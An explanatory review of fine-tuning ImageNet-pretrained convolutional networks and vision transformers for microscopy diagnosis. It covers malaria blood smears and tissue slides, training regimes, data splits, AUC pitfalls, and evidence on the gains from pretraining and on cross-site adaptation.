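# Fine-tuning ImageNet-pretrained networks for microscopy diagnosis: gains from small local datasets and the risk of spurious features

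## How a network trained on photographs is adapted to microscope images

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network trained on one image task and continuing its training on another, usually with far fewer images. In microscopy, the first task most often comes from ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs of everyday things, and the second from images a clinic has labelled, such as blood smears, parasites or slices of tumour. This lets a laboratory build a diagnostic classifier from a few hundred or a few thousand images of its own. The classifier can do well at the clinic that supplied the labels but much worse at another. This may be partly because it relies on spurious features, which are image properties that accompany the diagnosis in the training data but are not signs of the disease.

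A clinic might have 500 labelled images of blood smears and want a malaria classifier, software that takes an image and returns a probability of infection. The smears are stained with Giemsa, a dye mixture that turns the parasite's nucleus magenta-red and its cytoplasm light blue. Reading one slide by eye commonly takes a technician 10 to 15 minutes, according to *Automated Malaria Ring Form Classification in Blood Smear Images*, and tired readers miss parasites. Five hundred images are very few for training a network with millions of adjustable numbers, so the clinic would download a network in which most of those numbers already have useful values.

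### What the network computes

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters across its input. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds the results, so a large sum marks a spot where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The layer then sets negative sums to zero. It may also pool neighbouring values and normalise them, as *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) describes. Each filter produces one map of its responses, and the next layer's filters slide over those maps. The maps shrink with depth, so a single value near the end summarises a large part of the picture.

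Training sets the filter weights automatically. It starts from initial values, compares the network's outputs with the correct labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One pass through all the training images is an epoch.

The clinic's network might be a ResNet, a design that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) to make very deep networks trainable. They had found that adding layers to a plain network could make it worse. On ImageNet, the error rate was 27.94% with 18 layers and 28.54% with 34. The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting can't be the explanation. They added a shortcut around every few layers. If x enters a block and F(x) is what its layers compute, the block outputs F(x) + x. When a block's layers aren't useful, training can push F towards zero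 so that the block passes its input along. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, below the 18-layer network's 27.88%.

ResNet-18, the smallest of the family, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and ends with 512 maps of 7 by 7 values. It averages each map to one number. The resulting list of 512 numbers goes into a last layer that produces 1000 scores, one for each ImageNet category. (After each convolution comes batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using averages stored during training.)

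### What ImageNet contains, and what the layers respond to

The ImageNet photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and each has one of 1000 labels (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The categories include animals, plants, foods, tools and landscapes, but no blood cells or stained tissue. Dog breeds make up more than a tenth of the dataset (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*). Crowd workers checked the labels by confirming whether a photograph contained the proposed object, but they were not given alternative labels to choose from. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show several of the listed objects. Some labels are also wrong, and many of the photographs labelled "tiger cat" show tigers.

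Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that the features of GoogLeNet, another network trained on ImageNet photographs, progress fairly regularly from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects. One unit at first appeared to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. Closer study showed that it responded mostly to fur texture, and also to a spoon of similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. The intermediate features of such a network therefore do not correspond neatly to kinds of object, and it is hard to predict from their training on photographs what they will respond to in a blood smear.

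Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how much a network's layers depend on the task they were trained for. They split the 1000 ImageNet categories at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on one half. They then copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. Layers one and two transferred with almost no loss of accuracy. Also freezing layer three lowered accuracy slightly, and freezing layers four to seven lowered it further. Part of the loss in the middle layers arose because neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training, and the new upper layers could not recover the fit. This loss also appeared when the new upper layers were trained on the original half. In layers six and seven, specialisation to the old categories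 accounted for most of the drop.

Both halves of that experiment were photographs, which differ less from each other than from microscope images. Komura and Ishikawa (2017), in *Machine learning methods for histopathological image analysis*, argue that the early layers are still useful for tissue images because these, though they look little like cats and dogs, are also made of lines and arcs. They expected networks pretrained on enough varied tissue images to do better still, but none existed when they wrote.

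### Four ways to train on the clinic's images

The classifier can be written as h(f(x)), where x is the image. The function f is every layer except the last, and it turns the image into a list of features, which is 512 numbers in ResNet-18. The last layer, h, is called the head, and it turns the features into a diagnosis. For each possible answer, it multiplies every feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and then converts the sums into probabilities. The ImageNet head distinguishes categories the clinic doesn't need, such as planetarium and paddle, so the clinic replaces it with a new head that has two outputs, infected and uninfected, and weights that start at random. Loddo, Fadda and Di Ruberto (2022) did this with eleven ImageNet networks in *An Empirical Evaluation of Convolutional Networks for Malaria Diagnosis*.

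What remains is to decide where the weights of f start and which of them may change.

| Regime | Weights of f at the start | What training changes | Trainable weights in a two-output ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Random | Everything | About 11.2 million |
| Head-only fine-tuning | From ImageNet | The head | 1,026 |
| Partial freezing | From ImageNet | The head and the later layers | About 8.4 million if only the last of the four stages is free |
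| Full fine-tuning | From ImageNet | Everything | About 11.2 million |

Head-only fine-tuning, also called linear probing or fixed-feature transfer, can only reweight features learned from the photographs. If none of the 512 numbers varies with the presence of a parasite, no head can detect it. Full fine-tuning can change the features themselves, but it risks overfitting, which means memorising the training images instead of learning what infected cells have in common. Partial freezing lies between the two, though the table shows that it restricts a ResNet-18 less than one might expect, because most of the weights are in the last stage. A common variant, gradual unfreezing, trains the head first and then unfreezes earlier layers one after another.

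Training from scratch and full fine-tuning minimise the same training error and differ only in their starting weights, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) note in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Because 500 images are too few to determine 11 million weights, many settings of the weights fit the training images equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting weights. Settings that give the same predictions on the clinic's own images may give different predictions on another clinic's.

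The choice of which weights to train, and when, can greatly affect accuracy. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, includes a comparison on 6,163 image patches of lung nodules. Training only the head, which has 131,329 weights, gave an AUC of 0.595, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training all 46 million weights gave 0.900, and gradual unfreezing gave 0.875. The comparison used a single radiology dataset more than ten times the size of the clinic's, so the ranking may not hold for 500 blood smears.

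In malaria work, Loddo and colleagues stopped training after ten epochs because the networks then began to memorize individual images. *Malaria Parasite Cell Classification Using Transfer Learning with State-of-the-Art CNN Architectures* also gives ten epochs as the usual number. In *Deep Learning-Based Malaria Parasite Image Classification on Real Microscopy Data*, Branda, Andriani and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-layer ResNet from scratch to tell malaria species apart, rather than starting with one pretrained on photographs, and reached 96.9% accuracy in cross-validation.

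### From specimen to image file

A microscope image is produced in several physical steps, and clinics can do each one differently. For a thin blood smear, a technician spreads a drop of blood until the cells lie in a single layer. A thick smear packs more blood into a smaller area, which makes scarce parasites easier to find but leaves a cluttered background. According to Branda and colleagues, software has difficulty with overlapping cells, uneven staining, and parasites that are tiny relative to the field of view.

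Two laboratories that follow the same staining protocol can produce visibly different slides if they use different water or a different batch of dye. WHO's *Giemsa Staining of Malaria Blood Films* (2016) describes a properly stained film as critical for diagnosis, especially for identifying the parasite species. WHO has a separate procedure just for the water that dilutes the dye, *Preparation of Water Buffered to pH 7.2* (2016), because the water's acidity shifts the balance between red and blue.

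Tissue requires more preparation. The laboratory either freezes the specimen or fixes it in formalin and embeds it in paraffin. It then cuts the specimen into thin sections and usually stains them with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. A scanner photographs the whole slide, producing an image that can contain tens of billions of pixels, while the network takes an input of 224 by 224. Shrinking the image to that size would erase the cells, so software cuts it into patches, often around 256 pixels wide, classifies each patch and combines the results. Komura and Ishikawa attribute colour differences between slides to the reagents' maker and batch, section thickness, staining conditions and scanner model. Folds, dust, blur and marker pen also make slides look different.

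The microscope and camera also affect how a blood smear looks, through magnification, focus, lamp colour and the sensor's colour correction. The software then sets the resolution and compression of the saved file. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, include real biological differences between hospitals' patients among the factors that make one hospital's slides distinguishable from another's.

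Here, a site means a clinic or laboratory together with its patients, staining, microscope or scanner, and camera. Domain shift is any difference between a model's training images and its test images.

### Three questions inside "cross-site accuracy"

Suppose clinics in two other cities want to use the classifier from the clinic with 500 images. "Cross-site accuracy" could then mean any of three different results.

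The network's performance can be measured in three settings. One is on new patients at the first clinic, where the stain and camera stay the same. Another is at the second clinic, an adapted site, after the network has been fine-tuned on some of its images that the clinic has labelled. The last is at the third clinic, an unseen site, which installs the software but contributed no training images.

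A good result on one of these tests does not imply a good result on the others. Loddo and colleagues ran tests of the second and third kind with two public malaria datasets. Networks trained on one dataset were hard to apply directly to the other. The best network trained on images from both reached 97.45% accuracy. That figure describes performance after adaptation, so it does not predict accuracy at a clinic that has labelled no images. The comparison also involves more than a change of site, because one dataset contained healthy cells and a single parasite stage, while the other contained four parasite stages and no healthy cells.

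### Measuring performance

Sensitivity is the share of infected cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of uninfected cases that it labels uninfected. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and it can be high even for a useless classifier. If 10 smears in 100 are infected, a program that always answers "uninfected" is 90% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

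Sensitivity and specificity depend on a threshold, the probability above which the software reports an infection, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the classifier scores the negative case higher more often than not.

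Because AUC does not depend on the threshold, it can mislead when a model moves between sites. Suppose three infected smears score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and three healthy ones score 0.4 or less. With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies all six correctly. At another clinic, a paler stain lowers every score by 0.3. The infected smears still outrank the healthy ones, so the AUC is still 1, but only one of the three infected smears scores above the threshold. A cross-site study that reports only AUC can miss this failure.

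Howard and colleagues warn that AUC is uninformative when one class heavily outnumbers the other, which happens when a disease is rare. If one person in a hundred is infected, a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity will give 95 true positives and 495 false positives in 10,000 people.

### Splitting the data

All of these numbers should come from images not used in training, and how a study chooses those images determines what the numbers measure. The simplest method is to split by image. The larger of the two malaria datasets that Loddo and colleagues used holds 27,558 pictures of single cells from 200 people, or about 138 per person. If the pictures are split at random, nearly everyone will have cells in both the training and test sets. The test set then contains cells from the same blood, under the same stain, as the training set, so a network can score well partly by recognising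 the slide. Loddo and colleagues used 80% of the pictures for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They kept the classes balanced but don't mention keeping each patient's cells in a single set.

Splitting by patient keeps all of one person's images in the same set. Branda and colleagues did something similar by grouping images by slide. Splitting by patient also shows how small a dataset is. If the clinic's 500 images come from 50 people, a test set of one fifth holds ten patients. If five of them are infected, missing one lowers the patient-level sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

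Splitting by site keeps all images from some hospitals out of training. Howard and colleagues compared this with an ordinary split on H&E slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of data from many hospitals. They trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. Splitting by site lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, but the drop varied widely. Performance on tumour grade hardly changed for some cancers, while the AUC for genetic ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is no better than guessing.

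Splitting the malaria clinic's images by patient estimates how well the classifier will do on that clinic's future patients. Splitting the second clinic's images the same way estimates how well the classifier will do there after it has been adapted to that site. Only a split by site, or a new set of images from elsewhere, can help estimate how well it will do at the third clinic, and a test at one unseen site provides only one example of performance at a new site.

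## What ImageNet pretraining adds when labelled images are few

Researchers can measure what pretraining adds by training the same network twice on the same local images, once from random weights and once from ImageNet weights. Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis*, using 3,152 images of colorectal polyps (growths in the lining of the bowel) from 328 slides at a single medical centre. Seven pathologists labelled each image as either a hyperplastic polyp, which is usually harmless, or a sessile serrated adenoma, which can turn into cancer. The majority vote counted as the correct answer. The distinction is hard even for specialists, and pairs of pathologists agreed on 72.9% of the images on average.

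Wei and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on up to 2,175 of the images and tested it on the other 977.

| Training images | AUC from random weights (%) | AUC from ImageNet weights (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67.4 | 83.7 | 16.3 |
| 400 | 73.6 | 89.3 | 15.7 |
| 800 | 79.3 | 92.4 | 13.1 |
| 2,175 | 84.5 | 92.7 | 8.2 |

With 200 images, the pretrained network did almost as well as the randomly initialised one did with all 2,175. The gain from pretraining halved as the training set grew, but this may be partly because the pretrained network was nearing a ceiling. It improved by only 0.3 points between 800 and 2,175 images, and some of the labels are close to matters of opinion.

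The AUCs in both columns are probably too high. For each training run, Wei and colleagues averaged the network's five best test AUCs over 100 epochs, so they used the test images to select the result. Each slide also supplied about ten images, and they don't mention keeping all the images from a slide in the same set. Still, the 16-point gap is much larger than the variation between their ten repeated runs, which had standard deviations of 3.1 and 1.7 points.

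### Three explanations for the gain

Pretraining may help because the network reuses features learned from ImageNet. Good detectors of edges and textures are hard to learn from a few hundred images, and the ImageNet weights already contain some. If so, the gain should shrink as the local dataset grows, because the network can then learn its own detectors. The gain should also be larger for images that share more patterns with photographs.

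The gain could instead come from the scale of the weights rather than their pattern. In a 50-layer network, a signal is multiplied 50 times. If every layer shrank it by a fifth, less than one part in 50,000 would remain, and the error signal that guides training would fade similarly as it passed back through the layers. Batch normalisation corrects much of this, but the scale of the weights still affects how much a training step changes them. Pretrained weights have a scale known to work. If this explanation is right, pretraining should speed up training on datasets of any size but make little difference to final accuracy once there are enough images and training time.

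Pretrained weights may also restrain overfitting, as a linear model illustrates. Let X be a table with one row of features per image, y the labels, and w the weights. If there are more weights than images, many choices of w satisfy Xw = y. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from w₀, reaches the solution closest to w₀, because it changes w only along combinations of the rows of X. In all other directions, the weights keep their starting values, which are noise after a random start but have worked on a million photographs if they come from ImageNet pretraining. Deep networks behave only roughly like this. If the explanation holds, the gain from pretraining should shrink as the number of labelled images grows, and should be larger for larger networks.

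Reuse and restraint would both produce a shrinking gain, so a curve like the one for polyps cannot show which explains it. Wei and colleagues thought restraint more likely because ImageNet contains no tissue images. Reuse is still possible, though, because tissue contains the lines and arcs that Komura and Ishikawa pointed to. The role of scale is easier to isolate by experiment.

### Keeping only the scale of the weights

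In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested whether the scale of pretrained weights speeds up learning even without the pretrained features. They used photographs of the retina and chest X-rays rather than microscope images. For each layer of a pretrained network, they calculated the mean and variance of the weights, then drew new random weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. This kept the scale but destroyed the features. The resulting network learned faster than one with ordinary random weights.

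The scale of the starting weights also affected accuracy when images were scarce. With 10,000 retina photographs, a 50-layer ResNet reached an AUC of 93.3% starting from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from the scale-only weights and 94.8% from the full ImageNet weights. Scale alone accounted for 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained. With 100,000 photographs, the three sets of starting weights gave results within 0.2 points of each other, and with the full set of about 250,000, pretraining added only 0.3 points.

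Raghu and colleagues concluded that pretraining did little for accuracy on these tasks and that only the lowest layers were usefully reused. Copying just the first layer gave the largest single increase in training speed. Artificial striped filters, which respond to edges at set angles, worked as well in that layer as the pretrained ones, so the first layer's benefit need not come from photographs. The study's smallest training set had 5,000 images, ten times as many as the malaria clinic's, and the gain from pretraining at that size was already 2.4 points.

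Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, tested the same three starts on five medical datasets. One was a microscopy dataset, PatchCamelyon, which has 327,680 patches of lymph node tissue, each labelled cancerous or normal. The networks included DeiT-S, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and learns how to combine information across them. It must learn from data that nearby pixels tend to be related, whereas a convolutional network has that assumption built in.

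| Images and network | Random weights | Scale only | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,662 retina photographs, ResNet-50 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| 3,662 retina photographs, DeiT-S | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| 327,680 tissue patches, ResNet-50 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |
| 327,680 tissue patches, DeiT-S | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

(The retina scores measure agreement with the correct disease grades beyond chance, and the tissue scores are AUCs.)

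On the tissue dataset, scale accounted for nearly all of ResNet-50's small gain and none of DeiT-S's larger one. On the small retina dataset, most of the gain for both networks depended on the features. Matsoukas and colleagues concluded that feature reuse matters most for small datasets, for images that resemble ImageNet's, and for networks with few built-in assumptions. They regarded Raghu and colleagues' finding as an isolated case involving a large dataset unlike ImageNet. However, the two largest of the five datasets were also the two least like ImageNet, so the comparison can't show whether size or dissimilarity reduced the gain.

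The two studies also differ on small sets of retina photographs, where scale explains about three quarters of ResNet-50's gain in one and about 7% in the other. The two groups scored the task differently, and Matsoukas and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for the random start, while Raghu and colleagues used standard settings throughout. Such choices may affect how much of the gain scale explains.

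More recent evidence favours feature reuse as the explanation for the benefit of ImageNet weights. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) tested networks that generate brain scans and found that neither random weights with matched statistics nor pretraining on other radiology images reproduced that benefit. However, generating scans is a different task from diagnosis, and none of these studies ran the scale-only test on a small microscopy dataset. For the clinic with 500 blood smears, the evidence for feature reuse comes mostly from small sets of other medical images.

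### How the gain changes with the number of labels

Ciga, Xu and Martel (2020), in *Self supervised contrastive learning for digital histopathology*, trained networks on 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the labels in several tissue datasets. They compared starting from random weights, ImageNet weights and weights learned by self-supervised training on unlabelled microscope images. The self-supervised step trained the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of an image and different features for different images. They ran every setting five times, with ResNets of four depths.

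Pretraining helped most when labels were few. With 5% of the labels in a colorectal tissue dataset, a network initialized by self-supervised pretraining outperformed a randomly initialized one by more than 40%. But 5% was 3,750 images in that dataset and only 10 in a breast tissue dataset with 200 training images.

The scores below are macro-F1 for ResNet-18 with all the labels. Macro-F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right, and gives every class equal weight.

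| Tissue dataset | Training images | Random | ImageNet | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, cancer grades | 122 | 38.8 | 46.7 | 55.3 |
| Lymph node, three cancers | 187 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 82.5 |
| Breast, four classes | 200 | 47.1 | 73.1 | 80.0 |
| Breast, benign or malignant | About 3,950 | 72.4 | 73.9 | 76.3 |
| Colorectal, nine tissue types | 75,000 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 90.9 |

The number of images doesn't by itself predict the gain from ImageNet weights, which was 1.5 points with about 3,950 breast images and 10.1 points with 75,000 colorectal images. One possible reason is that the colorectal images came from only 86 slides, so many of them show similar tissue under the same stain. A count of images can greatly overstate how much independent information a dataset contains. The small gain on benign and malignant breast tissue also depended on the network. With ResNet-50, starting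 from random weights gave a score of 77.2, compared with 72.2 from ImageNet weights.

Ciga and colleagues also tried training only the head of ResNet-18. With the other weights frozen, ImageNet features scored 41.1 on average over the five datasets, not far above the 35.5 of an untrained network. When they trained all the weights, the network averaged 66.7 starting from ImageNet weights and 55.7 starting from random ones. On these tissues, ImageNet pretraining therefore helped more when training could adjust the features than when they were frozen.

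*IFC-SSL-Bench* (Yamachui Sitcheu, Fetescu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from ImageNet pretraining with about as many labelled images as a clinic might have. The task was to sort red blood cells into eight shape classes, using images from imaging flow cytometry, which photographs cells one by one as they stream past a laser. With 1% of the labels, roughly 430 images, ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's macro-F1 by 13.5 points to 79.5. With all the labels, the gain was 4.5 points. ConvNeXtV1-T, a newer convolutional network, gained 46.3 points with 1% of the labels, 24.0 with 10% and 8.2 with all of them.

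Pretraining did not always help when labels were few, though. The closely related ConvNeXtV2-T scored 2.3 points higher at 1% when trained from random weights. Pretraining reduces the number of labels a classifier needs, but 43 labelled cells were still far too few for eight classes. The best network trained on labels alone, a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, reached a macro-F1 of only 43.7.

Two other comparisons support this, though less clearly. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) found that self-supervised models reached about 80% accuracy on a public set of blood cell images when they started from random weights and 88% when they started from ImageNet weights. In *Transfer Learning Strategies for Pathological Foundation Models* (2025), a large vision transformer classified brain tumours from between 10 and 500 tissue patches per case. Increasing the number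 of patches from 10 to 500 raised its sensitivity by 0.455 with random starting weights and by 0.239 with ImageNet weights. The larger gain from random weights is consistent with all three explanations, but training updated only the head of the ImageNet version, so the starting weights were not the only difference.

With enough labels, a network trained from scratch can outperform pretrained ones. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) found this for small patches showing individual cells. At the largest training size, a purpose-built vision transformer trained from scratch beat large networks pretrained on tissue slides, the best of which had a macro-F1 of 0.78. A convolutional network trained from scratch on the same images scored only 0.47, so the choice of network mattered a great deal.

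### Images without stain and images unlike photographs

ImageNet weights also help with unstained cells, which suggests that their benefit does not come mainly from the strong colours of stained tissue. The gain was large for the red blood cells, and Graemer and Di Caprio (2026), in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, also found a gain without stain. They used phase-contrast microscopy, which turns differences in how cells slow down light into shades of grey, and they kept all cells from one source image in the same set. Pretraining raised the macro-F1 of the convolutional network EfficientNet-B5 by 4.3 points and that of a vision transformer by 3.4, even though the dataset was large and the randomly initialised networks trained for longer. A much smaller pretrained network, EfficientNet-B0, reached 90.0% accuracy,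 against 88.0% for EfficientNet-B5 trained from scratch.

These results suggest that outlines and textures are enough for pretraining to help. They also suggest that pretraining does more than speed up training, since networks trained from scratch did not match pretrained ones even with extra training time.

The evidence is less clear for fluorescence images, in which brightness shows where a tagged molecule is. Yamachui Sitcheu and colleagues compared random and ImageNet weights on images of immune cells in contact with each other. Each image combined an ordinary brightfield view with four fluorescence channels. With all the labels, ResNet-50 scored 0.870 from random weights and 0.752 from ImageNet weights. With 10% of the labels, it scored 22.8 points higher from random weights, the largest loss from ImageNet weights in any of these comparisons. But the other networks, ConvNeXtV1-T, ConvNeXtV2-T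 and a vision transformer, all scored 2.9 to 8.7 points higher from ImageNet weights when they had all the labels. Poor transfer to fluorescence therefore can't fully explain the ResNet-50 result, and something about that network or its training settings must also have mattered.

### Depth and image scale

A deeper network has more weights to fit and may need more images. When Wei and colleagues trained five ResNets from scratch on 200 polyp images, the 18-layer network had an AUC of 67.4% and the 152-layer one 62.3%. In Raghu and colleagues' tests with 5,000 retina photographs, convolutional networks about a third the size of ResNet-50 reached 93.6% from random weights, compared with 92.2% for ResNet-50. Pretraining added at most 0.3 points to the smaller networks. Some of the apparent value of pretraining may therefore come from compensating for a network that is too large for the data.

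Researchers can keep the early layers of a pretrained network and remove the more specialised later ones. Trelles Trabucco, Li and colleagues tried this in *Modality-Classification of Microscopy Images Using Shallow Variants of Deep Networks* (2020), with 2,310 training images from scientific papers. The task was to recognise which of four types of microscopy had produced an image, not to make a diagnosis. They removed blocks one at a time from the end of each pretrained ResNet and fine-tuned all the remaining weights.

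The best accuracy, 89.92%, came from a 152-layer ResNet with its last stage and about two thirds of the stage before it removed, 2.18 points above the complete network. Removing almost all of the network lowered accuracy to 58.19%. The improvement is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of 52 shortened versions, and an ordinary ResNet-18 with most of its layers fine-tuned reached 89.00%. Trelles Trabucco and colleagues did not train any of the networks from random weights, so their results help in deciding how much of a pretrained network to keep but don't measure how much pretraining adds. For a small laboratory, starting with ResNet-18 would be simpler than searching for where to cut a larger network.

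Image scale matters because the filters respond to patterns of particular sizes in pixels. Shrinking an image until a parasite covers only two or three pixels leaves no outline for a filter to detect. Graemer and Di Caprio found a related effect in vision transformers pretrained the same way. On small pictures of single cells, a transformer that cut each image into 8-by-8-pixel squares was 0.9 points more accurate than one that used 16-by-16-pixel squares.

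### Which features earned the accuracy

Nearly all of these scores come from held-out images made the same way as the training images. They show that pretraining helped the networks find features that predict the label, but they do not show whether those features are signs of the disease.

Kieffer, Babaie and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Histopathology Image Classification*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network to identify which of 24 slides a greyscale patch of tissue came from. After training on 100 patches per slide, the network identified the right slide for 74.87% of the test patches. The slides showed different parts of the body, so much of the information needed to tell them apart was in the tissue itself. But the ability to recognise slides could also raise a network's score on a diagnostic dataset that is split by image rather than by slide, if certain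 slides contain mostly one diagnosis.

Trelles Trabucco and colleagues found that their best fine-tuned ResNet-50 mistook an electron microscope image for a fluorescence image. Electron micrographs are normally grey, but someone had coloured this one red and green for publication. When the researchers converted it to greyscale, the network classified it correctly. Relying on colour would have given the right answer on ordinary electron micrographs, so the accuracy score would not have revealed that the network was doing so.

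## How much fine-tuning helps at the clinic that supplied the labels

When a classifier does poorly at a second clinic, fine-tuning it on that clinic's labelled images usually makes it much better there. This is the best-supported benefit of fine-tuning, with evidence from malaria parasites, white blood cells and breast tissue. The size of the gain is harder to establish because few studies make all the comparisons needed. A good study would test the network on the same diagnostic task, with the same local patients, before and after fine-tuning. It would also include a network fine-tuned directly from ImageNet on the local images, because the first clinic's images may have contributed little.

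### A large gain on malaria cells

Loddo and colleagues report one of the largest gains. They trained their eleven ImageNet-pretrained networks on malaria cells from the US National Institutes of Health and tested them on cells from MP-IDB, a second public collection, where accuracy ranged from 32% to 69%. They then fine-tuned these networks on half of the MP-IDB cells, and accuracy on the other half averaged 92.59%.

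Subtracting one result from the other would be a mistake because the two tests used different tasks. In the first, the networks had to separate ring-stage parasites, the youngest form in the blood, from three later stages that the NIH images don't include. In the second, they had to identify the stage after training on examples of all four.

The low scores are also odd. Four networks of different designs (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet) scored exactly 68.23%, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. All four probably assigned the same label to every image, and 68.23% of the test images had that label. The printed average for this test is also inconsistent with the scores. It is given as 60.61%, but the eleven scores average 56.29%.

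A better comparison is with the same eleven ImageNet networks fine-tuned directly on MP-IDB cells, without the NIH images, to classify the same four stages. Loddo and colleagues found that these averaged between 88.75% and 91.64% accuracy, depending on whether the training set held 100, 200 or 300 images per stage. Training on the NIH cells first therefore added about one to four points. Even that is uncertain, because the directly fine-tuned networks trained on 80% of the MP-IDB cells and the others on only half. The test sets also seem to have had only 39 images each, so a single image changes the accuracy on a set by 2.6 points. Nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/195, which is what five test sets of that size would produce.

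Another experiment gave a similar result. MP-IDB includes both *Plasmodium falciparum* and *Plasmodium vivax*, the two species that cause most human malaria. Networks fine-tuned only on *vivax* cells averaged 78.60% accuracy at identifying the parasite's stage in other *vivax* cells. Training on *falciparum* cells first raised the average to 79.35%. Three networks improved, three got worse and five didn't change, and the scores are consistent with test sets of only 14 images.

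Most of the improvement in these experiments came from the local labels. ImageNet networks adapted well to a new malaria dataset of about 1,300 cells, most of them rings, whether or not they had already been trained on another laboratory's parasite images. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how far fine-tuning can improve a classifier that has failed at a new site, because the failing score came from testing the networks on a task they had not been trained for.

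### Changing the threshold, the head or the whole network

A clinic can adapt a disappointing classifier to different depths. In *Clinically Oriented Evaluation of Transfer Learning Strategies for Cross-Site Breast Cancer Histopathology*, Stanescu and Stoica-Spahiu (2025) compared three. They fine-tuned a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet on a large public set of breast tissue patches from Kaggle. It reached an AUC of 0.876 on new patients from that set. They then moved it to BreaKHis, a set of benign and malignant breast images from 82 patients, photographed at four magnifications. They kept all of each patient's images in the same subset.

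The lightest of the three adaptations was threshold calibration, which changes no weights and uses labelled local images only to choose a new threshold. The other two were head-only fine-tuning and full fine-tuning, each run for five epochs.

| Magnification | AUC, threshold calibration | AUC, head-only fine-tuning | AUC, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40× | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 100× | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
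| 200× | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 400× | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

The AUCs in the first column don't depend on the threshold, so they describe the network as it came from Kaggle. Its ranking was poor, which calibration can't fix. Calibration would help if a paler stain had lowered every score equally. Even with the best threshold for each magnification, the average of sensitivity and specificity was between 0.57 and 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. The best thresholds ranged from 0.14 to 0.77, so a single threshold would not have worked well for all four magnifications.

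Training only the head helped a little at low magnification and not at all at 400×. Full fine-tuning raised the AUC by at least 0.19 at every magnification. It took about four hours for each one on a single graphics processor, compared with 45 minutes to train the head and two minutes to set the threshold. A clinic that has already paid experts to label the images would spend little more on a few hours of computing.

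Some of the published numbers conflict, so the ordering of the three methods is more reliable than the exact values. The best result in the abstract is an AUC of 0.983 at 400×, but two of the paper's tables list 0.931 for the same network. Stanescu and Stoica-Spahiu explain that one figure averages over the two classes and the other treats cancer as the positive class, but with only two classes the AUC is the same either way. They also list 19,320 images across the subsets, while BreaKHis has 7,909. For head-only fine-tuning at 40×, they report a sensitivity of 0.959 and a specificity of 0.782, which average 0.87, but another table lists that average as 0.63.

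The test set is also small, with only about 12 people (15% of 82 patients). The study didn't fine-tune an ImageNet network directly on BreaKHis or test at a third site. Its results support full fine-tuning for a laboratory that has labelled its own slides, but they can't show whether the Kaggle images were needed or how well the adapted network would work elsewhere.

Results for white blood cells follow a similar order across more datasets. In *Improving the generalizability of white blood cell classification with few-shot domain adaptation*, Chossegros, Delhommeau and colleagues (2024) trained a network on cells from Barcelona and Munich, then adapted it separately to other datasets using at most 100 labelled images from each. They also tried a colour transform, which shifts every image towards a common colour style before classification. The results below are averages over eight datasets.

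| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity, averaged over cell types |
|---|---|---|
| Local images only | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Barcelona and Munich only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Both, head-only fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Both, full fine-tuning, no colour transform | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Both, full fine-tuning, colour transform | 0.89 | 0.84 |

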